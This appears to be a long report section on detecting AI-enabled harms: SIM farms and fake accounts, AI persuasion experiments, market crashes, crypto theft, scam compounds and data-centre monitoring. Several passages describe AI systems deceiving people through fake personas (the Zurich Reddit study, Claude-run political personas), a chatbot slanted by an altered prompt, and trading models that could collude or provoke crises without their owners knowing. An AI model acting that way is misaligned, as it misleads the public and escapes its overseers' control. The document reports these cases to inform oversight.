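In September 2025 the U.S. Secret Service (2025) announced that it had found more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards at several sites around New York. It said that someone had used the equipment to threaten members of the government anonymously. It was more tentative in saying that the devices "could" disable mobile phone towers, and that early analysis pointed to contact between foreign state actors and people already known to law enforcement. The sites were within 35 miles of the UN General Assembly, then in session, but investigators had not linked a direct plot to the event, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Secret Service dismantles telecom threat capable of crippling NYC cell service* (2025). The agency did not mention an influence campaign.

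On 10 October, police in Latvia, supported by Europol, the EU's police agency, seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 cards. The operators had rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries under the cover of a legitimate business, according to Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*. Customers could use the numbers to register anonymously with more than 160 online services. Authorities estimate that customers opened over 49 million accounts, according to The Record's *SIM cards seized by Latvian state police*.

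Investigators tied the Latvian service to fraud against more than 3,000 people, including through fake shops and messages from scammers posing as victims' sons and daughters in trouble, according to Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025). Europol also linked it to extortion, migrant smuggling and the distribution of child abuse material. Here too, nobody alleged an influence campaign. The 49 million figure is an estimate of accounts opened, most of which investigators have not connected to any particular crime. The Latvian police noted that no court had yet found the suspects guilty.

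The cards in the racks were probably a small fraction of those the service had used. If each platform accepted a number only once, opening 49 million accounts on 160 platforms would have required roughly 300,000 numbers, more than seven times as many as the police found.

Ukraine offers better evidence of political use. In July 2023 its cyber police raided a network with about 150,000 SIM cards and said the operators had used fake accounts to spread Russian propaganda about the war, as well as for fraud. Ukraine is a party to that war, so its account is not neutral, but the case shows how the same equipment can be used for both fraud and propaganda.

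The price of fake accounts may also hint at influence operations. University of Cambridge researchers spent a year tracking what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. On WhatsApp and Telegram, which show users each other's numbers, prices rose by 12 to 15% in the month before national elections. That fits a rise in demand from political operators who want local numbers, but prices alone don't identify the buyers.

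### Why the racks exist

SIM farms supply phone numbers for opening accounts in bulk. Operators need them because many platforms text a code to each new user's phone, which makes it harder for one person to open a thousand accounts. Persuading people does not itself require SIM cards, so this use of the equipment would disappear if platforms dropped the check. If platforms asked for passports, operators would need stolen or forged documents.

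The check adds a cost that varies widely by country. The Cambridge team found an average price of about $0.10 per verification in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are harder to get anonymously. At those prices, 10,000 accounts would cost about $1,000 in Britain and $49,000 in Japan, both small sums for a government.

Where a platform accepts an email address instead of a phone number, operators don't need SIM cards, but they can still leave registration records. In July 2024 the US Justice Department said it had disrupted a network of 968 accounts on X that an employee of the Russian state broadcaster RT had helped to create with AI-assisted software. The operators had registered the accounts with email addresses on two internet domains they controlled. Investigators followed those registration records and did not need to find physical equipment.

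### Laws against SIM farms

Britain has banned SIM farms. *UK to ban 'sim farms' used by scammers to send mass fraud* (The Star, 2025) described the ban as the first in Europe. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law in April, and the ban took effect about six months later. It covers devices that can use five or more SIM cards, at once or in turn, for calls or texts. Owners have a defence if they can prove a good reason, such as broadcasting, public transport or tracking freight. Sellers must take reasonable steps to check that the buyer has such a reason and keep a record of the sale, much as DNA suppliers are supposed to do. Offenders face an unlimited fine in England and Wales and up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland, but no prison sentence.

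Other governments are also restricting SIM boxes. In August 2026 the Russian business site BFM.ru reported that private individuals in Russia would lose access to them.

A ban does not make the devices easier to find. Investigators in Lithuania struggled to pinpoint SIM boxes inside large commercial buildings, according to the Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*. Their raids in October 2025 found nearly 200 of the boxes. Jackson (2026) notes in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* that British investigators have found SIM farms in ordinary homes.

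A SIM farm leaves a physical signature, but a mobile operator can detect it much more easily than a police officer on the street can, because every SIM card has to connect to a network. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) describes how the British operator VodafoneThree spotted suspicious activity and passed the information to police, who arrested eight people and recovered more than a million stolen payment card details.

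The British rules target fraud and fit influence operations less well. From 18 January 2027, mobile operators must limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM can send, according to Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026). That limit will affect a fraudster who texts thousands of strangers, but not someone opening a fake account, who only has to receive a code. The ban also doesn't reach foreign farms. The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again* reported doubts about its effect because many scam calls are thought to come from abroad. Ministers can extend the ban to electronic substitutes for physical SIM cards, but when the bill was before Parliament, the fraud minister, Lord Hanson, called physical farms the most immediate and proven risk, according to Comms Council UK (2026).

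### Campaigns that need no fake accounts

An organiser who pays real people to spread a message does not need SIM farms. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee that published videos by popular political commentators. The commentators used their real names and had large audiences, and several said they had not known where the money came from. A platform looking for false identities would have found none, though the bank transfers left a trace.

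Someone who controls a chatbot can influence its users without paying commentators. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. People noticed within hours because the replies were public and often had nothing to do with the question. A slight slant in private conversations would be much harder to spot, since each user sees only their own chat. Outsiders can test a chatbot for bias by asking it the same questions repeatedly, but they cannot easily tell a deliberate slant from an accidental one caused by the training data.

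AI also makes fake accounts more convincing. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI's personas included a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. The researchers wrote in a draft that the AI had changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters. After an outcry over the lack of consent, they decided not to publish, so the result never went through peer review.

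Platforms can still see things that readers cannot, such as login times, devices, internet addresses and which accounts act together. AI developers can see how their models are used. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. The operation used Claude to write comments and to decide when each persona should like, share or ignore a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. As with hacking, this monitoring does not cover open-weight models.

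### How persuasive is AI?

The largest experiment so far appeared in *Science* in December 2025. A team led by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with people whom no model had tried to persuade.

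Models using a combination of the most effective methods moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. These are large effects for a conversation of around ten minutes. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one of the models remained.

The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims. Extra training for persuasion raised their effect by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point on average. Accuracy fell, and nearly 30% of the claims in the most persuasive setup were inaccurate. The training also made an open model small enough to run on a good home computer about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Controls on advanced chips would therefore do little to stop this use of AI.

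A smaller study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025, found that personal details mattered more. In debates among 900 people, GPT-4 did better than human opponents mainly when it knew facts such as a person's age and political leaning. The *Science* experiment's finding on personal details is more convincing because its sample was larger, but neither study gave a model the years of personal data that some companies hold.

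Another team tested chatbots during election campaigns and reported the results in *Nature*, also in December 2025. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their national votes in 2025. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which the researchers put at roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier American elections. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

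All these participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, usually for money, whereas a real campaign first has to get people's attention. In 2025, researchers at Yale and elsewhere tried to account for this with two survey experiments involving about 10,400 people and a simulation of campaign costs. They found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen either one. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional methods, but that conventional methods could reach far more people.

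### Has it changed an election?

The public evidence from the elections of 2024 and 2025 does not show that an AI-run campaign changed any result. The Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. It found no sign of a measurable effect on the American result that year either, but said that researchers lacked the data to be sure. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won with 63% of the vote.

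Romania comes closest to a counterexample. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the little-known nationalist Călin Georgescu had won with 23% of the vote. The court cited undeclared campaign spending and the hidden use of digital technology and AI. Declassified intelligence reports described payments to influencers and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active in the last two weeks of the campaign. The reports did not show how much of this involved AI or how many votes it moved. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns, which ended up helping Georgescu.

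Measuring such effects is difficult even with good data. A 2023 study in *Nature Communications* matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with the Russian posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. One per cent of users, most of them already strongly Republican, accounted for 70% of the exposure. The researchers found no measurable change in attitudes or voting, but they could not rule out small effects, which can decide a close election.

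In January 2026 an international group of researchers warned in *Science* of "AI swarms", thousands of AI personas that keep consistent identities and join online communities. Even if a swarm persuades nobody directly, it might give people a false impression of what most others think, or make them stop trusting anything they read. False news can also move financial markets before anyone corrects it.

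Felix Simon and Sacha Altay made the sceptical case in a 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that misleading material was already plentiful and attention is scarce, so making such material cheaper to produce adds little. Most voters also have settled loyalties and get much of their news from sources they know.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about past elections. Their point about attention is weaker for chatbots that people already consult, because a user who asks about a candidate is already attentive. The experiments suggest that these conversations can shift opinions, but they do not show that any major developer is using its chatbot to do so.

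### Platform duties and government trackers

No arms control treaty covers influence operations, and it is unclear what inspectors would count. Governments disagree about where foreign propaganda ends and free speech begins, and many openly broadcast to other countries. Export controls don't help either, because posts can cross borders without a licence and the software that writes them has many harmless uses.

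The EU relies on platforms instead. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to elections, take steps to reduce them and pay for independent audits. They must also keep a public archive of advertisements and give vetted researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It opened a case against TikTok over the Romanian election within two weeks of the annulment.

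In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly for an inadequate advertising archive and for obstructing researchers' access to data. Researchers need this access because they have lost other sources of data. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to track how posts spread, in August 2024, and X began charging high prices for data it had once given them free. The American government regards the European rules as censorship, and later in December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Act, and four anti-disinformation and anti-hate campaigners from entering the country.

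The United States has also shut down much of its own monitoring. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to extend it, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the small office that replaced it in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and in August Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to wind down the intelligence agencies' centre on foreign influence.

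Rubio said the State Department's office had worked to silence Americans, and Bondi cited more pressing priorities and a risk of abuse. The concern about domestic speech had some basis, since the Global Engagement Center had given a grant to a British group that also rated American news sites. But the units did work that private researchers cannot fully replace. In October 2024 a video appeared to show an election worker in Pennsylvania tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. Within about a day, the FBI and two other agencies said publicly that Russians had made it. Researchers at Clemson University had already recognised the style of a known Russian group, but they had no secret intelligence to check their conclusion against.

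## Financial attacks: trading records, bank identity checks and scam compounds

Attacks on finance may aim to disrupt markets, steal from institutions or defraud large numbers of people. A false story can move share prices as well as votes, and someone who can break into a network can often steal money through it. Disrupting a market or robbing an exchange takes little more than a computer, and most of the evidence is in records of trades and payments. Mass fraud has so far also needed thousands of workers, and some of the compounds that hold them are visible in satellite images.

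CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) includes financial meltdowns from AI trading among the catastrophes that governments should prepare for. It defines catastrophes as events that require the highest level of state response and cause large-scale losses of life or economic vitality. No financial accident or attack involving AI has come close to meeting that definition.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

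On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* (Schiffrin, 2025) puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion.

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studied it using exchange records of each trade and the accounts behind it. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only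 about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and the number of waiting buy orders shrank to less than 1% of its level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini steadied, and more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for $1 and others for more than $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

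Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out after 12 days, but the full explanation took almost five months. In it, they blamed the crash on a combination of the fund's selling program and other automated trading. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing for the last few buy orders.

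Almost five years later, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. Sarao had adapted ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at a time and keep moving them so that they were unlikely to be filled. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think that many people want to sell. According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao's program ran for more than two hours just before the crash and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini. The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao admitted manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. How much his spoofing contributed to the crash is still uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that the bogus trades "may have contributed".

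Sarao was one man with a computer, so no satellite or inspector could have spotted him. The evidence was in the exchange's records, but he cancelled the great majority of his program's orders, so anyone who looked only at completed trades would have missed most of what it did.

The SEC responded to the crash by requiring a single record of orders across American share and options markets, called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Before that, investigators had to combine mismatched data from separate systems. The new record was not complete until July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). It does not include the futures market, where the crash began.

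Regulators are already reconsidering the record, partly because of its cost. Its annual budget reached $248 million in 2025, more than four times the original estimate. Because of privacy concerns, the SEC has also let exchanges remove customers' names and addresses, so investigators must use an older system to learn who owns a suspicious account. In August 2026 the SEC's chairman called for further changes (Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). Schiffrin, who works for a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants to keep the record. The privacy objection has some merit, because a database of everyone's trades would attract hackers. But faster trading, with or without AI, makes a complete record more useful.

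### The Pentagon image of May 2023

On 22 May 2023, several Twitter accounts shared a picture, probably made with AI, of an explosion near the Pentagon. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% shortly after 10 a.m. and rebounded as news spread that the picture was fake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The dip lasted ten minutes, according to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023).

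The timing suggests that the picture moved the market, but share prices often move by that much for no obvious reason. Snopes, a fact-checking site, says only that the picture "may have caused" the dip. To test this, an investigator would compare the times of the posts and the trades, and look for accounts that had bet on a fall just beforehand. The investigator could not tell from the picture alone whether its maker wanted to profit, cause alarm or play a joke.

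A hoax in April 2013 did more damage without AI. Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the Dow Jones index fell about 1% before recovering within minutes. People and trading programs acted on the report because it came from the agency's account, so a stolen account may still be more useful to an attacker than a convincing picture.

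### How circuit breakers work without a diagnosis

Exchanges can limit the damage before anyone understands what caused it. American markets have circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices fall too far. According to JD Supra, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% rule applies.

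The SEC began testing separate rules for individual shares in June 2010, a month after the flash crash, and approved the present version in 2012 (SEC, *Investor Bulletin*). Each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses (*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*).

These rules depend only on prices, so they work the same way whether the cause is a faulty program, a false report or a real disaster. On 9 March 2020 they halted the whole market as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19 and a collapse in oil prices. A halt gives people time to check the news and decide what shares are worth. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have helped, but it happened only once, and prices might have recovered without it.

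Circuit breakers do not show who caused a fall, and small falls do not trigger them. The dip after the Pentagon picture was less than a twentieth of the size needed to halt the market. Someone who repeatedly caused such dips could make money without triggering a halt, and investigators could identify them only from trading records.

### AI agents that trade alike or collude

Regulators worry that AI could cause a crash without anyone intending it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that firms using similar AI models might hold similar investments and all sell at once in a crisis. According to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, the Bank also said a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, or collude with other models without its owner knowing.

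These are warnings about what could happen. The Bank said in April 2025 that fully autonomous AI trading did not yet seem widespread. A year later its deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden, told Parliament that financial firms were not using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In June 2026 Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

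The experimental evidence on herding is mixed. In 2025 two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, had language models repeat an experiment in which people trade one after another, each with a private hint about an asset's value. The models relied more on their own hints and followed the crowd less than human traders had. But the researchers could make the models herd by telling them to maximise profit. The experiment used a simple market and models that are now out of date, so it is weak evidence of how thousands of newer agents would behave when trading at once. The Bank of England is working on more realistic simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

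The evidence for collusion is stronger but also comes from simulations. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let simple learning programs trade in an artificial market. The programs learned to trade less aggressively against one another, which raised their profits, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Real markets have many more participants and change constantly, which may make collusion harder to learn.

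If it did happen, investigators would have trouble proving it. Collusion cases usually rely on messages between the people involved, and American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it. Trading records could show several programs behaving as if they had an agreement, but there would be no messages and perhaps no person who had intended anything.

Regulators have so far responded mostly with guidance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data. In June 2026 it warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify financial risks and "strongly" encouraged company boards to consider safeguards (The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). It proposed 12 practices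 for firms and has since finalised them (the FSB's *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies*). In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who also heads the Bank of England, listed advanced AI among the main financial risks in a letter to G20 finance ministers (Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026).

The Bank of England may introduce new rules for AI agents. Breeden said existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and suggested considering a kill switch that could stop trading across the market if faulty AI caused a meltdown. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers called this a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. A kill switch aimed at AI would need a way to tell which orders came from AI agents, which circuit breakers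 do not need.

### Following the money from Bybit

On 21 February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Five days later the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea and listed about fifty cryptocurrency addresses connected with it. There is no public evidence that the thieves needed AI, but the AI agents that now carry out network intrusions could make similar attempts cheaper.

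Anyone could follow the stolen money, because cryptocurrencies record every payment in a public ledger called a blockchain. The ledger shows the sending address, the receiving address and the amount, but not who owns the addresses. Stolen cryptocurrency leaves a far better trace than cash would, because investigators can follow the payments from one address to the next until some of the money reaches a company that knows who its customers are.

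Tracing the stolen money did not stop the thieves from moving most of it. The FBI asked exchanges and other services to block payments from the listed addresses, but the thieves were already spreading the money over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. Bybit offered rewards of 5% to whoever froze stolen money and 5% to those who helped trace it. Soon after the theft, companies had frozen about $42 million, or 3% of the total, and SecurityWeek found little sign of further freezes. In April, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said about 28% had become untraceable. A later count on Bybit's tracking site put the figure at more than 60%, according to The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack*.

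Most blockchains have no central operator that can reverse a payment the way exchanges reversed trades after the flash crash. Some services automatically swap one cryptocurrency for another without asking who the customer is, and others mix many people's money so that outsiders cannot match deposits to withdrawals. Investigators can therefore see a theft in progress but find nobody able or willing to stop it.

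Cryptocurrency theft leaves almost no physical trace, but it can fund weapons programmes that leave extensive ones. United Nations experts have reported that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to help pay for its nuclear and missile programmes.

### Checkpoints that exist because the law requires them

In ordinary finance, several parties can refuse a transaction. Investors usually reach an exchange through a licensed broker, which must check orders before passing them on. After a trade, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller, guarantees payment and demands deposits from brokers whose positions look risky. Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity. Sanctions bar them from dealing with listed people, companies and governments.

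These checks can work even by accident. In February 2016 hackers, whom the United States also links to North Korea, tried to move nearly $1 billion out of the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the payments failed, partly because the thieves had chosen a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" also appeared on a sanctions list, which prompted a closer look. The thieves still got $81 million into the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos, which were not then legally required to carry out money-laundering checks.

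Identity checks are a legal barrier, unlike the physical need for uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear bomb. A thief faces a check only where a government requires it and a company carries it out. People can also build financial services without these checks, as they have with some cryptocurrency services. Money tends to move to the places where the checks are weakest.

Governments can make money-laundering services harder to use. In October 2025 the US Treasury cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, from the American financial system. It accused the group of laundering at least $4 billion, including money from North Korean thefts and online scams. Thieves and scammers often use the same launderers, so closing one can hurt both.

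Brokers can also fail to stop their own mistakes. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders to exchanges in 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. Knight was licensed, and a rule required it to check its orders. An AI agent with a valid account could cause similar trouble if the broker's limits were too loose.

AI can help criminals get past bank identity checks. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes office warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, including altered or invented identity documents for opening accounts. SIM farms can supply phone numbers for the same invented customers. Banks also use AI to check identities and look for money laundering, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Unlike a website that checks only a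 phone number, a bank can compare a customer's documents with how the customer later uses the account, though the money may be gone by the time the account looks suspicious.

### The scam compounds of South-East Asia

Scam compounds are guarded sites where workers contact strangers online and draw them into fake romances or investments. Many of the workers are trafficking victims held by force. The US Treasury estimates that Americans lost at least $10 billion in 2024 to scams based in South-East Asia.

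Kinetz (2025), in *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams*, counts around 30 compounds along Myanmar's border with Thailand, and they are easy to see. C4ADS, an American research group, examined satellite images of 21 of them and found construction or expansion at 14 during 2025. Photographers in Thailand could see what appeared to be dishes for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on the roofs of KK Park, one of the best-known compounds (Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar junta says it seized 30 Starlink receivers in scam center raid* (2025)).

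The compounds need power, internet access and workers, and governments have tried to cut off all three. Thailand has at times stopped supplying electricity across the border, but solar panels have since appeared at some sites. In February 2025 a joint operation released thousands of workers, yet the scams continued.

Myanmar's army announced a raid on KK Park that October. It said it had detained 2,198 people, and it seized 30 Starlink terminals (Gulf News' *2,000 detained, 30 sets of Starlink terminal seized*). Two days later SpaceX said it had cut off more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres, over eighty times as many as the army had seized (Arab News' *SpaceX says ‘disabled’ 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers* (2025)). Even so, workers told Kinetz that Starlink still worked at two other compounds in December. Frontier Myanmar's *Starlink troopers* describes fears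 that shut-offs would also affect civilians and resistance groups.

Satellite images also let outsiders check the army's claims. By mid-December the government said it had demolished 413 buildings at KK Park. The Centre for Information Resilience, a London research group, found that the first wave of demolition had flattened 31 buildings and damaged at least 78 more. Images from 4 December showed most of the buildings wholly or partly intact, although the streets looked empty.

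Much of the scam work moved elsewhere. About 1,500 of KK Park's estimated tens of thousands of workers had left through official channels in Thailand. One worker said her company had moved dozens of staff and their computers to a nearby compound to restart a scam aimed at older American men. Other workers heard of moves to Cambodia, and recruiters advertised for displaced workers on the messaging app Telegram.

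In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running scam compounds that used forced labour, and sought to keep about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. The company denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, and thousands of workers left compounds in Cambodia in the following weeks. A scam business can continue after its compound empties, as KK Park's workers had found, but billions of dollars are harder to replace than a building.

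Getting the authorities to shut down the compounds has been harder than spotting them. An armed militia allied with Myanmar's army protects most of the compounds on the Thai border, and analysts told Kinetz that some of the people who led the KK Park raid had profited from scams. Myanmar Witness' *Reported explosions, shutdowns and the raid at KK Park* confirmed that soldiers were there but noted local media claims that the raid was a publicity stunt. Jason Tower, an expert on organised crime in the region, told Kinetz there was "no real political will to crack down".

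### Whether AI could empty the compounds

Scam workers spend much of their day typing friendly messages, which language models do well. Gilad Gressel and colleagues, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of these scams and concluded that 87% of the labour was structured conversation that AI could take over. They also ran a week-long trial in which volunteers chatted with a person and an AI agent without knowing which was which. The volunteers complied with a harmless request from the AI 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators. The trial was small and nobody lost money, so it does not show that AI could keep a victim paying for months, but it does make a much smaller workforce plausible.

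A gang that replaced hundreds of typists with software could work from a few ordinary flats, without dormitories, guards or rows of satellite dishes. One recruitment notice Kinetz found already seemed to offer remote work from the town of Myawaddy. There is no public evidence that AI has emptied a compound yet, and the construction in 2025 suggests that the bosses still expected to need the space. Gangs may also keep workers because captive labour is cheap and some victims want a video call with a convincing person, although deepfakes are making those calls easier to fake.

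Fewer captive workers would be a great relief, but outsiders would lose their best witnesses. Kinetz learned from people trapped inside the two compounds that Starlink was still running there. Without such witnesses or a large site to photograph, investigators would depend mostly on the payments. A victim still has to send money to an account or a cryptocurrency address, and a bank that asks why a retired customer is suddenly transferring her savings may be the only outsider to see the fraud in time to stop it.

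## AI chips and data centres: the physical input to digital harms

AI systems that write scam messages, break into networks or argue about elections all depend on compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

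Compute is AI's closest equivalent to uranium, a physical input that can be monitored. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives five reasons to base monitoring on compute: advanced AI requires it, large collections of chips are hard to hide, governments can withhold chips but not ideas, inspectors can count chips, and very few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. The supply of fermenters and pesticide ingredients is not concentrated in this way.

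The comparison with uranium holds only until a model is trained. Each bomb needs its own uranium, but anyone who has a trained model can copy it and run it on other machines. Monitoring chips is therefore a good way to learn who can build the leading models, but a much poorer way to learn who is using one to cause harm.

### What outsiders can see

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the large ones need rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, combines these images with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". Its analysts found one site knowing little more than the county it was in. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite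 images, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

The largest AI data centres are easy to spot. OpenAI's Stargate complex in Abilene, Texas, covers about 3.5 square kilometres, according to Epoch AI. The largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site in China, so this kind of research extends beyond the United States. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of average American power generation.

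*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists other methods that need no permission from the country under suspicion. Infrared cameras can detect waste heat, and electricity records allow a rough estimate of how much computation a site is doing. Customs records may show a region importing far more chips than its declared data centres could use, much as imports of growth medium exposed Iraq's biological weapons plant. Banks can flag unusual purchases, and employees can report what they have seen.

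None of these methods reliably shows what the chips are doing. From above, a building where a company trains a new model may look just like one where it runs old models for customers. Outsiders may not know which company is using the building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that AI companies' deals to rent compute are sometimes secret. Sites below 100 megawatts also get less press coverage, although together they could hold a significant amount of AI compute.

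### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a site can be before outsiders can no longer find it. They measure size in H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a standard unit. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building, so the researchers think outsiders could still find most sites of this size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and detection becomes much harder.

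The evidence for the 10,000-chip figure is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from a single test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but the test included only four smaller sites. Electricity records cannot conclusively identify AI data centres of this size either, because many ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines draw as much power around the clock. Intelligence agencies may have better, unpublished methods.

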